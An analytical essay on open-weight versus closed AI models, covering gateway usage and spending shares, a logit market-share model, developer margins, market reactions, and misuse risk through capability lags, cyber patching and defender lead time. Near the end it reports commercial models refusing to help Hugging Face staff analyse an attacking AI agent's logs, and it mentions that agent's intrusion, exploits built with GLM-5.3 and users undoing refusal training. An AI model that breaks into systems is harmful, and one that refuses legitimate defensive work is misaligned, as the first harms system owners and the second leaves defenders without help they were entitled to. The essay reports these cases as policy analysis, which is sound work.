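Some of the "dominated" closed models were probably better value than they looked, because public benchmarks tend to overstate how good open-weight models are and prices per token leave out the cost of extra attempts. OpenRouter gives some support to this explanation. It found that only a few developers had models that could work well as agents in January and February 2026, and that use of open-weight models grew quickly once they could do so too. But agents sent only about a fifth of tokens in December 2025, so weakness at agent work does little to explain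 why people kept choosing closed models for everything else.

Much of the missing demand for open-weight models proved real in 2026, as their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from a fifth, the 2025 average, to almost four-fifths. But the predicted saving did not reduce total spending. Between early January and late November, the average price of a paid token fell by 84%, but customers used 52 times as many paid tokens, so total spending rose to 8.4 times its earlier level. Nagle and Yue's calculation holds usage constant, so it fairly measures how much customers were overpaying for their 2025 workload but poorly predicts their later spending.

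Switching to cheaper open-weight models explains roughly three-tenths of the fall in prices, according to an OpenRouter breakdown reported by 凤凰网. Greater reuse of cached text explains somewhat more, and new models with lower launch prices explain very little.

### Products built on open weights

Some of the largest users of open-weight models may not appear in any of these figures. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months examining why American companies adopt Chinese models. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and reviewed the companies' internal model evaluations. The committees concluded that companies choose Chinese models for their cost, the freedom to customise them and performance close to the frontier. They also found that no American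 open-weight model matched the Chinese ones on price and performance.

That last finding predates Amazon's Ergo, which processed 2.51 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in its first week, about 1% of the platform's recent weekly volume. It is too early to tell whether American companies that now use Chinese weights will switch to Ergo.

The committees say that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model once, train it further, rename it and build it into a product without telling anyone where it came from. Companies that buy the product may not know which model they depend on. Three adopters chosen for an investigation into adoption can show why companies use these models, but not how many do. The committees also favour building an American alternative, which gives them a reason to stress how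 far Chinese models have spread.

Activant Capital, an investment firm, lists Cursor, Perplexity, Notion and Shopify among companies that use fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular job. Notion reported that fine-tuning cut its response time from two seconds to 350 milliseconds. The medical company OpenEvidence makes billions of calls a week to fine-tuned models through Baseten, a hosting provider. OpenRouter handled an average of about four billion requests a week over the year, so OpenEvidence's traffic alone may be comparable to OpenRouter's. Activant invests in the sector and its figures come partly from companies with something to sell, but even if the figures were greatly exaggerated, a lot of use would still be outside the gateways.

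Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. One download can serve millions of requests, or only a few if someone tries the model briefly and deletes it. The counts also omit the modified copies that a company makes for itself.

Hidden use adds to open-weight tokens and tasks, perhaps by a great deal. It adds less to spending on models, because a company that runs free weights itself pays for hardware and electricity but pays the model's developer only if the licence requires it. Closed models also have a large amount of hidden use, since people who subscribe to ChatGPT or Claude do not go through a gateway either.

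### Which "most use" is true

The market claim is true of tokens on the gateways. Open-weight models have handled most of the tokens on Vercel's gateway since August, and they handled almost four-fifths of those on OpenRouter in late November. It is unknown whether they handle most tokens worldwide, because the gateway data exclude both closed developers' direct traffic and open-weight models run on private hardware. Either could be much larger than the gateway traffic.

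Measured by spending, the claim is false on both gateways and almost certainly false in the market as a whole. Closed models still receive nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter, even though its customers are especially willing to leave them, and Anthropic's direct revenue is far larger than OpenRouter's customers' total spending. But the open-weight share of spending is rising quickly, and on Vercel's gateway it more than tripled in two months.

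The claim was also false for customers in mid-2026, when about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers and about 6% of Ramp's AI-buying businesses showed signs of using open weights. Those figures are probably too low now, because they predate a more than doubling of open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway. But to reach half, the Vercel figure would have to rise about fourfold and the Ramp figure about eightfold. Nobody has published a count of tasks, although the claim's premises are about tasks.

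## How the gap turns into market share and revenue

Economists often use the logit model to predict how customers divide among competing products. In this setting, each AI model has an appeal that rises with its capability k and falls with its price p:

appeal = θk − λ ln p

The coefficient θ (theta) measures how much buyers care about capability, and λ (lambda) measures how much they care about price. Each buyer also has a random preference for or against each model, which stands for things like familiarity or the software the buyer already runs. Buyers choose the model with the highest total. If the random preferences follow the distribution that logit assumes, then

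share of a model = e^(its appeal) / sum of e^(appeal) over all models

A weaker or more expensive model therefore keeps some customers, whereas the simple threshold model gives every task to the cheapest adequate one.

Dividing one model's share by another's removes everything they have in common. For one open-weight and one closed model,

open share / closed share = e^(−θg) × r^(−λ)

where g is the score gap and r is the open-weight model's price divided by the closed model's. The formula contains the gap but not the level of either model. If both improve equally and their relative price stays the same, their shares don't change, however capable or cheap they become. For the open-weight share to rise, the gap has to narrow, the open-weight model has to become relatively cheaper, or buyers have to care less about extra capability.

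*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates θ at 2.74 and λ at 0.69 from OpenRouter's usage data. It measures capability in standard deviations across all priced models, and the frontier gains about one standard deviation a year. The table applies these estimates to an invented market with two models.

| Case | Gap | Open price relative to closed | θ | Open-weight share of tokens |
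|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.76 | 1/10 | 2.74 | 38% |
| Both models improve equally | 0.76 | 1/10 | 2.74 | 38% |
| Gap narrows | 0.39 | 1/10 | 2.74 | 63% |
| Open-weight model gets cheaper | 0.76 | 1/20 | 2.74 | 50% |
| Buyers care less about capability | 0.76 | 1/10 | 2.00 | 52% |

The open-weight share of tokens can fall even if the lag in months stays the same. If the frontier advanced twice as fast, a gap of 0.39 would double and the share would fall from 63% to 37%. Even with 63% of tokens, open-weight models would receive only about 14% of spending if they were priced at a tenth of closed models.

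### What a narrower gap does to closed firms

Between early 2024 and May 2026, the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model on OpenRouter fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. At the frontier's pace, that is a change from about nine months to four and a half. Zhang and colleagues calculate how much a narrowing of that size would help an open alternative that starts with 19% of the market:

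1. The gap closes by 0.36 (the two published figures are rounded), which multiplies the open alternative's appeal relative to closed models by e^(2.74 × 0.36), or about 2.7.
2. A share of 19% means odds of 19 to 81, or 0.23. Multiplying by 2.7 gives 0.63.
3. Odds of 0.63 correspond to a share of 39%.

The pressure on closed firms roughly doubles as well. Suppose every closed firm stopped improving its models while the open alternative kept improving at the frontier's old pace. Each closed firm would lose share at a rate equal to θ times the open alternative's share times the frontier's yearly growth. Over a year, a closed firm would lose 41% of its own share if the open alternative had 19% of the market, and 66% if it had 39%.

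The narrowing is measured, and θ is estimated, from 11,004 weekly observations of 261 model versions. The rise from 19% to 39% is simulated and did not happen on OpenRouter. Statistical uncertainty in θ alone would put the final share anywhere from 33% to 45%. The simulation holds prices and everything else constant, and it depends on two choices that make it a poor guide to actual shares.

The calculation represents open weights differently from the theory. In the theory, the "open alternative" is a model that anyone can host at cost. In the data, it is a remainder made up of free services, models without matching benchmark scores and very small models. Paid open-weight models such as DeepSeek's account for more than half of the observations of paid models but are outside this remainder, so the 19% is not the open-weight share of tokens.

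The calculation also starts from a 19% share taken from the last quarter of the data, when the gap had already narrowed. By the same formula, the narrowing should have raised the share from 8% to 19%. But the remainder's actual share fell as the gap closed, from 27% up to May 2025 to 15% afterwards. This doesn't refute the logit model, because free services can shrink for many reasons. Still, the calculation mainly shows how strongly shares respond to the gap if buyers care about capability as much as the estimate implies.

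How much buyers care about the gap varies greatly with the work. In programming, Zhang and colleagues put θ at 3.0, so a gap of 0.39 makes the open-weight model about 3.3 times less attractive at the same price. In trivia, θ is 0.5 and the same gap hardly matters. The researchers also find that θ for the whole platform fell from 3.19 before May 2025 to 2.56 after it, which would favour weaker models. They suggest θ fell because traffic had concentrated on a few strong models that differ little from one another. But the fall is smaller than its margin of error, so it is weak evidence that buyers have become less demanding.

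#### How much price matters

Estimates of price sensitivity vary. *State of AI* found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Under the logit estimate of λ, a small model that cut its price by 10% would gain about 7% in use. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found a gain slightly above 10% for the same price cut.

These studies compare different things. The lowest figure comes from comparing all models, and expensive models also tend to be better, which hides the effect of price. Zhang and colleagues hold benchmark capability constant, but expensive models may have other advantages that benchmarks miss. Demirer and colleagues compare companies that host the same model and look at day-to-day price changes, so quality differs much less. Their estimate is the most believable of the three, but it covers customers who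 change host and keep the same model, whereas customers who leave a closed model have to test a new one.

Zhang and colleagues accept that their figure is probably too low, and other methods in the same work give values of λ up to about 2. At that value, a tenfold price advantage would far outweigh even the 0.76 gap. The logit model is therefore more useful for showing what has to change than for forecasting an exact share.

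### How readily customers switch

The logit formula describes market shares after customers have had time to adjust. Zhang and colleagues estimate that half of the adjustment to a new model or price happens within five and a half weeks. They also found that, in 277 applications that use OpenRouter, a new frontier model typically became one of an application's ten most-used models a week after it reached the platform. Old models lost share because applications replaced them, not because the applications using them were shrinking.

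A frontier version's share of revenue halves within 12 weeks of its launch period and falls by 96% within a year. Newer models from rival developers take about four-fifths of the lost share. The decline is fastest in programming, where the half-life is nine weeks. The half-life is about seven months in role-play, and in translation frontier models show no decline over the first year. A developer that releases one flagship a year instead of two would spend half of each cycle selling a model that has already lost most of its share. Moonshot AI may be in this position if the American chip rule slows its releases as much as the company expects.

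Demirer and colleagues, whose work replaces a preliminary 2025 analysis by Fradkin, also had data on companies that buy models through Microsoft's Azure cloud instead of the gateways. The share of these companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of those using several models still relied on one for over 90% of their use. Demirer and colleagues think these companies were experimenting rather than dividing work between models in a lasting way. Azure offered mostly OpenAI's closed models at the time, so the companies had less choice. The data also end before the open-weight surge of 2026.

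A company that uses one model at a time can still change models often, and when it switches, it may move nearly all its work at once. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank. The same saving would tempt companies less if their stored conversations, configured coding agents and access permissions were tied to one supplier, because they would have more to rebuild.

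The plain logit model also assumes that a new model takes customers from all others in proportion to their shares. Demirer and colleagues found an exception in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, whose new versions took demand mainly from older ones and barely affected other developers' models. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of logit in which models from the same developer are closer substitutes. In that version, a developer's own new models accounted for about a third of an old model's decline, compared with about a seventh in plain logit. If open-weight models are also closer substitutes for one another, a new one will take more customers from other open-weight developers than plain logit predicts.

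### Who earns money from open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can host the model and compete with the developer for customers. Demirer and colleagues report that the number of hosting providers on OpenRouter rose from 27 in late 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and that each of the 14 most widely hosted open-weight models had at least ten hosts. Hosts changed the price of an open-weight model in about 10% of weeks, weighted by use, compared with 1% for closed models. They also compete on speed. Some hosts run a model more than five times as fast as the slowest host of the same weights, and faster hosts tend to charge more.

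Zhang and colleagues used this competition to estimate how much developers can charge for their own open-weight models. They compared each developer's price with that of the cheapest outside host. If the cheapest price is close to the cost of running the model, the difference between the two prices is the developer's gross margin, the part of the price left after that cost.

| Developer | Implied gross margin on its own open-weight models |
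|---|---|
| Alibaba | 83% |
| Mistral | 66% |
| Moonshot AI | 19% |
| DeepSeek | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% |

The figures are medians from price records that end in February 2026. They would be too high if hosts sold at a loss to win customers, and a developer that runs its own model more cheaply than anyone else would earn more than they imply. Still, on these figures, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI appear to have had little room to charge for training costs on top of running costs.

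A model with a lower margin needs more revenue to recover its development cost. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a frontier model with a 60% margin has to reach annualised revenue of about three times its development cost within a month of launch. With Moonshot AI's 19% margin, the same calculation gives eight to ten times. In practice, developers reuse data, methods and base models, so no single version has to recover the full cost.

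Other companies can earn money from open weights without paying for any training. Most of the money that OpenRouter's customers spend on open-weight models goes to outside hosts. In 2025 OpenRouter charged a 5.5% fee on the credits customers bought, whichever model they used. Product makers such as Cursor can build on free weights and charge subscribers. Buyers have put a high value on businesses that connect customers to models. According to *The AI Model Wars Are Creating a Market for Routers*, a blog post by the software vendor DualEntry, the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter in August 2026, and days later Nvidia reportedly agreed to pay $12.9 billion for Hugging Face.

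#### How Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek try to get paid

Moonshot AI sells subscriptions and API access, and it has moved away from discount pricing. It charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, roughly half the price of OpenAI's flagship at the time but more than twice that of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A few months later, it charged a third less for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It waited nearly two weeks to publish that model's weights, which kept other companies from hosting it in the meantime. This head start was useful because the model's share of revenue may halve in twelve weeks.

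Taboga reports that the company's annual recurring revenue was $300 million in June 2026, less than half a percent of Anthropic's more recent figure. It was reportedly planning to list in Hong Kong at a value of about $30 billion, a hundred times that revenue. Within days of launching Kimi K3, it had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. Customers it turned away could go to an outside host once the weights were available, so an open-weight developer short of chips loses revenue even when its model is in demand.

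Z.ai has tightened its licence. It published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the permissive MIT licence, as Matsuoka notes, which let any host sell access. The licence for GLM-5.3, released two months later, added the security review for very large companies that want to host the model. The stated purpose is security, but the rule also gives Z.ai some control over the largest cloud companies, the competitors best able to undercut it. Smaller hosts can still undercut it freely.

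At the end of August 2026, after customers had adopted its models, DeepSeek nearly quadrupled the price of V4 Flash. Zhang and colleagues describe the increase as the end of a promotional launch price. Competition from outside hosts limits how far a developer can raise prices this way. If these hosts can run the same weights profitably at the old price, customers who care about cost can move to them without changing models.

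### How closed developers respond

Closed developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 at about a twenty-seventh of the price of OpenAI's o1-preview. Zhang and colleagues found only 17 price cuts among 246 paid models on OpenRouter in the eight weeks from the day of the release, including five by DeepSeek and three by Meta. Price changes in those weeks were less than a third as frequent as at other times.

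Prices fall mainly because developers release new models that offer more for the money. Adjusted for capability and other features, the price of using a model fell by about 71% a year between early 2024 and October 2026, while the prices of existing models hardly fell. In the logit formula, a closed developer that releases a cheap small model changes the relative price without changing its flagship. OpenAI did this in autumn 2026 with GPT-6 Luna, and xAI did it earlier with Grok Code Fast 1, a closed coding model released in August 2025. Demirer and colleagues say such models caused the open-weight share of OpenRouter tokens to drop from 45% that month to 25% in December.

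Whether premium prices can last is disputed. *Up the Stack*, an essay on competition in AI, argues that models are largely undifferentiated and easy to switch between, so competition will probably push the price of using them towards the cost of running them. It warns that developers may avoid this by moving into products that lock in business customers. Matsuoka sees two viable strategies for a closed developer: keep charging a premium for the minority of work that needs the best model, or enter the mass market and accept thin margins. Large developers are trying both. Their flagship prices have held up so far, but better cheap models keep arriving, so customers need to pay those prices for fewer and fewer tasks.

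#### Products around the model

Closed developers also sell products that an open-weight release doesn't replace. Taboga lists what a customer needs besides the weights: software that manages the model's work, tools such as a browser, access to current information, enough computing power, and contracts that cover security, uptime and data handling. A bank may also need a supplier it can hold liable, and downloading the weights doesn't give it one. Hosting providers can supply some of these things, and those protect closed developers only where the hosts' versions are worse or less trusted.

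Coding tools show how far this strategy can go. Cursor built its business largely on Anthropic's models and was one of Anthropic's best customers. Anthropic then launched Claude Code, a direct competitor. According to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers*, Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot now have roughly equal market shares, which total more than 70%. A developer that owns the product keeps the user's subscription and chooses which model the product runs on. But competing with customers gives them a reason to find another supplier, and open-weight models are an obvious choice because their developers can't withdraw them.

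Some closed developers also publish open-weight models, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma. Taboga compares this with the history of open-source software. Free operating systems and databases did not eliminate the industry's profits, and companies such as Microsoft and Amazon came to earn money by running free software for customers. Firms that sold only the kind of software that had become free did worse. The comparison has limits, because volunteers could write much of the early free software, while each new generation of AI models needs a very expensive training run. Someone still has to pay for that training if the money goes to hosts and product makers.

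### How financial markets reacted

Two studies use market prices to infer what investors expected from open-weight models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) examined US bond yields around 47 model releases between late 2022 and August 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. A bond's yield is the return investors get for holding it, and long-term yields partly reflect expectations about growth, inflation and borrowing. The study added up daily changes in yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, compared them with the general trend, and allowed for overlapping releases.

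Yields on 30-year government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around releases of open-weight models. The difference was statistically clear and did not depend on any single release. Neither a model's performance nor its distance from the frontier explained it. The rise around open-weight releases was less certain, and in some checks it could not be distinguished from the general trend.

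Björkegren suggests that open weights might lead more companies to borrow for their own AI projects, or that investors might expect more growth, or more risk, from them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and the pattern may not reflect AI at all. With 47 windows of 31 trading days in under three years, an average day falls into about two of them, so a modest overlap between release dates and other economic news could produce the pattern. The study also found no consistent effect on the shares of American technology companies, which would have been more direct evidence about who gains or loses revenue.

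Taboga compared share prices around two prominent Chinese releases, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. The comparison covers the days when market commentators saw a reaction, which came after a delay for R1 and immediately for K3.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
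| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not yet listed | −35.1% |

Taboga's explanation is that investors learned different things from the two releases. DeepSeek reported very low training costs, so investors feared that AI developers would need fewer chips. Moonshot AI made no such claim for Kimi K3 and priced it close to frontier models, so investors learned that one more company could supply a model of that quality. The most exposed companies sold similar models and little else. Alibaba and Tencent also publish strong open-weight models, but their shares barely moved because models are a small part of their business. Futures linked to the unlisted Anthropic and OpenAI fell 1.8% and 5.0%, though few people trade these futures.

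The large falls at Zhipu and MiniMax fit the idea that open-weight models compete most closely with one another. Before Kimi K3, Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model. But these are raw price changes over two or three days, and both periods included company earnings reports. The July period also included a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax was listed by January 2025, so nobody can tell whether DeepSeek R1 would have hurt their shares as badly.

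The fear behind the January 2025 fall proved wrong. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

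## When a gap protects against misuse: thresholds and lead time

A harmful task, like a useful one, has a capability threshold, the level of ability a model needs to do it. Suppose again that the best open-weight model is at 142 and the best closed model is at 150. If writing a convincing scam email takes a model at 120, criminals can already do it with downloaded weights, so the gap makes no difference. If breaking into a certain kind of network takes a model at 145, only the closed model can do it, and the gap keeps that ability out of open weights until an open-weight model reaches 145.

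Some thresholds move because a defender is working against the attacker. A fraudster's model has to get past a bank's detection software, so how good it needs to be depends on how good the software is. In such cases, the attacker's success depends on how capable their model is relative to the defender's.

One attack can involve all of these. An intruder might trick an employee with an email, use an unknown flaw to reach the main servers, and hide from the company's monitoring. A gap at any necessary step can stop the attack, unless the intruder has another way to do that step.

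### Harms already within reach

Bengio and colleagues list scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery among the current misuses of AI, though they found little systematic data on how common these are. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) links open-weight models in particular to faked intimate images and AI-generated child abuse material. People who already have a good enough model on their own computers could do the same damage whether the frontier is a month or three years ahead.

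Society can still adapt to such harms. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the damage from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. Their example is a criminal who sends AI-written emails to steal a company's secrets. The company can hide its staff's contact details so that the emails are harder to send. It can train staff and limit access to sensitive files so that fewer emails succeed. It can keep false documents on its servers so that a successful theft is worth less. These defenses work better if the company sets them up before the emails arrive, which is only possible for capabilities that criminals don't have yet.

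### Why a lag only sets a date

When a harmful task's threshold lies between the two models, the lag determines when the capability reaches open weights:

date in open weights = date at the frontier + lag

If a closed model crosses a threshold on 1 January and open-weight models lag by six months, anyone can download the capability around 1 July. With a four-month lag, the date moves up to 1 May. Open-weight models can cross every threshold that the frontier crosses, even if they never catch up to it.

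Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why leading developers can stay ahead while AI capabilities steadily spread. Falling training costs help both leaders and followers. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The paper follows a hypothetical "Capability X" as costs fall. A large investor reaches it first, then a mid-sized company, and finally an individual. By then the large investor is well past X, but its lead does not stop the individual from reaching X.

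This model at first assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. Published weights shorten the wait a great deal, because the individual gets X as soon as any developer that can afford to train it releases the weights. The relevant lag is therefore the lag of the strongest developer willing to publish.

In the 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack the power grid. A government that cares about the frontier can watch the few largest computing clusters. To contain a fixed capability, it has to watch more people every year, because the capability keeps getting cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of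 land is a suspect. Real nuclear weapons were easier to control. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that they depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck, and that controlling them still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

Something like this has already happened with hacking. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. In September, after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its finding fits independent estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months on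 cyber tasks.

### What the months are worth

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. The value of this lead time depends on how much of that preparation they complete.

In an invented example, a new capability threatens a large number of computer systems, and defenders repair them at a pace that halves the vulnerable share every three months. After t months of repair, the share still vulnerable is

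share left = 2^(−t/3)

With a six-month lag, 25% of systems are still vulnerable when the capability reaches open weights, compared with 40% for a four-month lag. The table also includes some less favourable cases.

| Repair effort (invented) | Vulnerable after a 4-month lag | Vulnerable after a 6-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the share every 3 months | 40% | 25% |
| Same pace, but work starts 2 months late | 63% | 40% |
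| Halves the share every 12 months | 79% | 71% |
| Nobody repairs anything | 100% | 100% |

Starting repairs two months late has the same effect as shortening the lag by two months. If defenders repair nothing, or wait for the first attacks before they begin, every system is still open when attackers get the capability, and the lag has only postponed the harm. The example treats all systems as equal, but real attackers would look for valuable targets among the 25% that remain unrepaired.

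#### How fast defenders repair

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview, so it is a test of what they do with a head start. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox.

Repairs to open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, went much more slowly. Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. A wider count by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found 97 confirmed patches for 1,596 reported flaws. Anthropic noted that the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws had barely begun.

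The fix rate was not much better after nearly five months, when GLM-5.3 was already public. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's published records and found 202 of 26,153 findings marked as fixed in its ledger and 421 on its dashboard. Both figures are under 2% of the total, and fewer than one finding in ten had reached a maintainer. Garrity works for a security company that sells competing information about flaws. The total also includes minor bugs and false alarms, so maintainers probably fixed a higher share of the dangerous flaws. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that outsiders could not check Anthropic's data.

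Based on these numbers, the supply of people who can check reports and write patches seems to limit how much a head start helps. If maintainers can fix 100 flaws a month, two more months of lag allow 200 more fixes, whether the AI has found 1,000 flaws or 26,000. Large companies that repair their own code are in a better position, as in the case of Firefox.

A patch also protects people only once they have installed it, and until then it can help attackers find the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into attacks on Firefox. The attacks worked on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each, though similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed. Writing fixes faster without also delivering them faster may therefore put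 users at greater risk for a while.

#### Was the delay of 2026 worth much?

In October, Nathan Lambert argued that if Mythos Preview's weights had come out in April, cyber incidents would have increased, but the world would have been "more or less fine". By then, GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible harm. A wave of critical flaws that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are weak evidence about what an April release would have done, because the largest software companies had been repairing their products for months by the time GLM-5.3 came out, whereas an April release would have caught them unprepared.

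#### The chance that protection comes first

Attackers may not wait for an open release. They can steal weights, distill a closed model or buy access through intermediaries. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calculates the probability that selected defenders have protection in place both before attackers obtain a substitute and before the model becomes public:

probability = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

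Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. In Commey's illustrative baseline, defenders take an average of about five months to deploy protection (μ = 2.5), and attackers take about a year to find a substitute (λ = 0.95). A six-month window then succeeds 60% of the time and a four-month window 50%. Even an unlimited window would succeed only 72% of the time, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first.

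Commey also gives a case in which defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A one-year window then works 11% of the time, and a longer one does not do noticeably better. These rates are assumptions, and Commey says nobody has measured them. But the formula shows that we can't judge a lag by its length without also knowing how fast both sides work.

### When attackers and defenders compete

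When attackers and defenders both use AI, a lasting gap between their models could protect people permanently. Toner describes an argument that defenders can always use the newest models against attackers with older ones, for example by using GPT-6 to stop attacks planned with GPT-5. If both sides improve at the same pace, the defender stays ahead. Pilz and colleagues see the same possibility and add that leading developers can also run more copies of their models than attackers can.

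Contests therefore depend on the score gap, while the date a fixed capability spreads depends on the lag. If frontier models improved faster and the lag stayed the same, the score gap would widen. Defenders with the best closed models would then have a larger advantage in contests, but no more time to prepare for any particular capability.

This advantage exists only where defenders use the better model. Suppose the best closed model scores 150, the best open-weight model scores 142, and a hospital protects its network with software built on a model that scores 135. Attackers using the open-weight model are then seven points ahead of the hospital, although eight points behind the frontier. Toner accepts that strong models can defend against weaker ones in some cases, but treats this as one use of the adaptation buffer, since someone still has to build and install the defences.

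Pilz and colleagues name further limits. The defender's lead shrinks if models approach a point where extra ability is no longer useful. Defensive software may need legal permission to enter sensitive networks or act without a human. Some contests favour the attacker so strongly that a better model is not enough. In software, an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while a defender has to test every patch before installing it, so the defender may need a considerably stronger model just to keep up.

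### Who gets the lead time

The best-supported objection is that many defenders cannot use the best closed models. Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview for four to five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Everyone else had to wait for Claude Fable 5 in June, which left them two to three months. At the pace in the repair example, roughly 35% of the partners' systems would still have been vulnerable by then, and more than half of everyone else's. Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, still a tiny fraction of those that write or run important software.

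OpenAI likewise limited GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, to vetted defenders. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O’Shei (2026) welcomes the head start this gives defenders but notes that large companies depend on open-source projects whose independent maintainers have no such access. If those maintainers don't fix a flaw, it also affects the companies that use their code.

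A model's safeguards can also block defenders who have ordinary paid access. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face. According to Commey, commercial models refused to help the company's staff analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agent because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own hardware. This is one case, and nobody knows how often such refusals happen.

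If attackers replace a withheld model faster than excluded defenders do, withholding it gives attackers the capability for longer than those defenders. Commey proves this in a formal model but does not conclude that developers should publish, because publishing also helps casual criminals who would never have found a substitute. Open weights can help defenders work on private code, run first checks and draft patches, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026). But the savings from a cheaper model disappear if it raises so many false alarms that people spend more time checking them.

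### Harms with no quick defence

Lead time helps little when the defence takes much longer than the lag. If an industry needed three years to halve its vulnerable share, a six-month lag would still leave 89% of that share exposed. Toner worries that the operators of critical infrastructure may be this slow to change. Biology may be harder still. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model may not quickly find a cure for a biological agent designed with a weaker one.

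The lag can still help despite this objection, because some preparations do not require a cure. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment, while stressing that these are only sketches by a non-expert. But for defences that take a long time to build, a lag of months helps only if governments start long before any model crosses the threshold. Toner therefore proposes lengthening the buffer by delaying the release of open equivalents of frontier models and by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier.

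### When the frontier jumps

A stable lag also means that any sudden jump at the frontier later reaches open-weight models. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking ability that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had ever measured. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described the gap as preparation time for defenders, but warned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat these jumps. Open-weight models soon came close to doing so. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while the hacking ability available to everyone had risen.

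Sudden jumps in capability make defenders' work harder even when the lag doesn't shrink. Suppose ten harmful tasks have thresholds spread between 150 and 160. If the frontier climbs through that range over five months, defenders face ten deadlines in succession. If it jumps ten points in a day and an open-weight model later makes the same jump, all ten deadlines arrive at once, and defenders have to prepare for all ten tasks in the time they would have had for one.

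Toner also considers a case with no lead time, in which someone discovers a technique that makes existing models much better at hacking. Attackers could apply it to weights they had downloaded months earlier, so they would have the capability as soon as the technique became available.

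## What open release adds to the misuse of closed models

If a new technique made existing models much better at hacking, a closed developer could retrain its model or restrict access to it. An open-weight developer could do the same on its own service, but not for copies that people had already downloaded.

| Measure | Closed model | Downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for misuse | The developer can check traffic on its service | The developer sees nothing |
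| Refusing harmful requests | Refusal training, plus filters outside the model | Refusal training, which users can undo |
| Banning a user | Possible, though the user may open a new account | Impossible |
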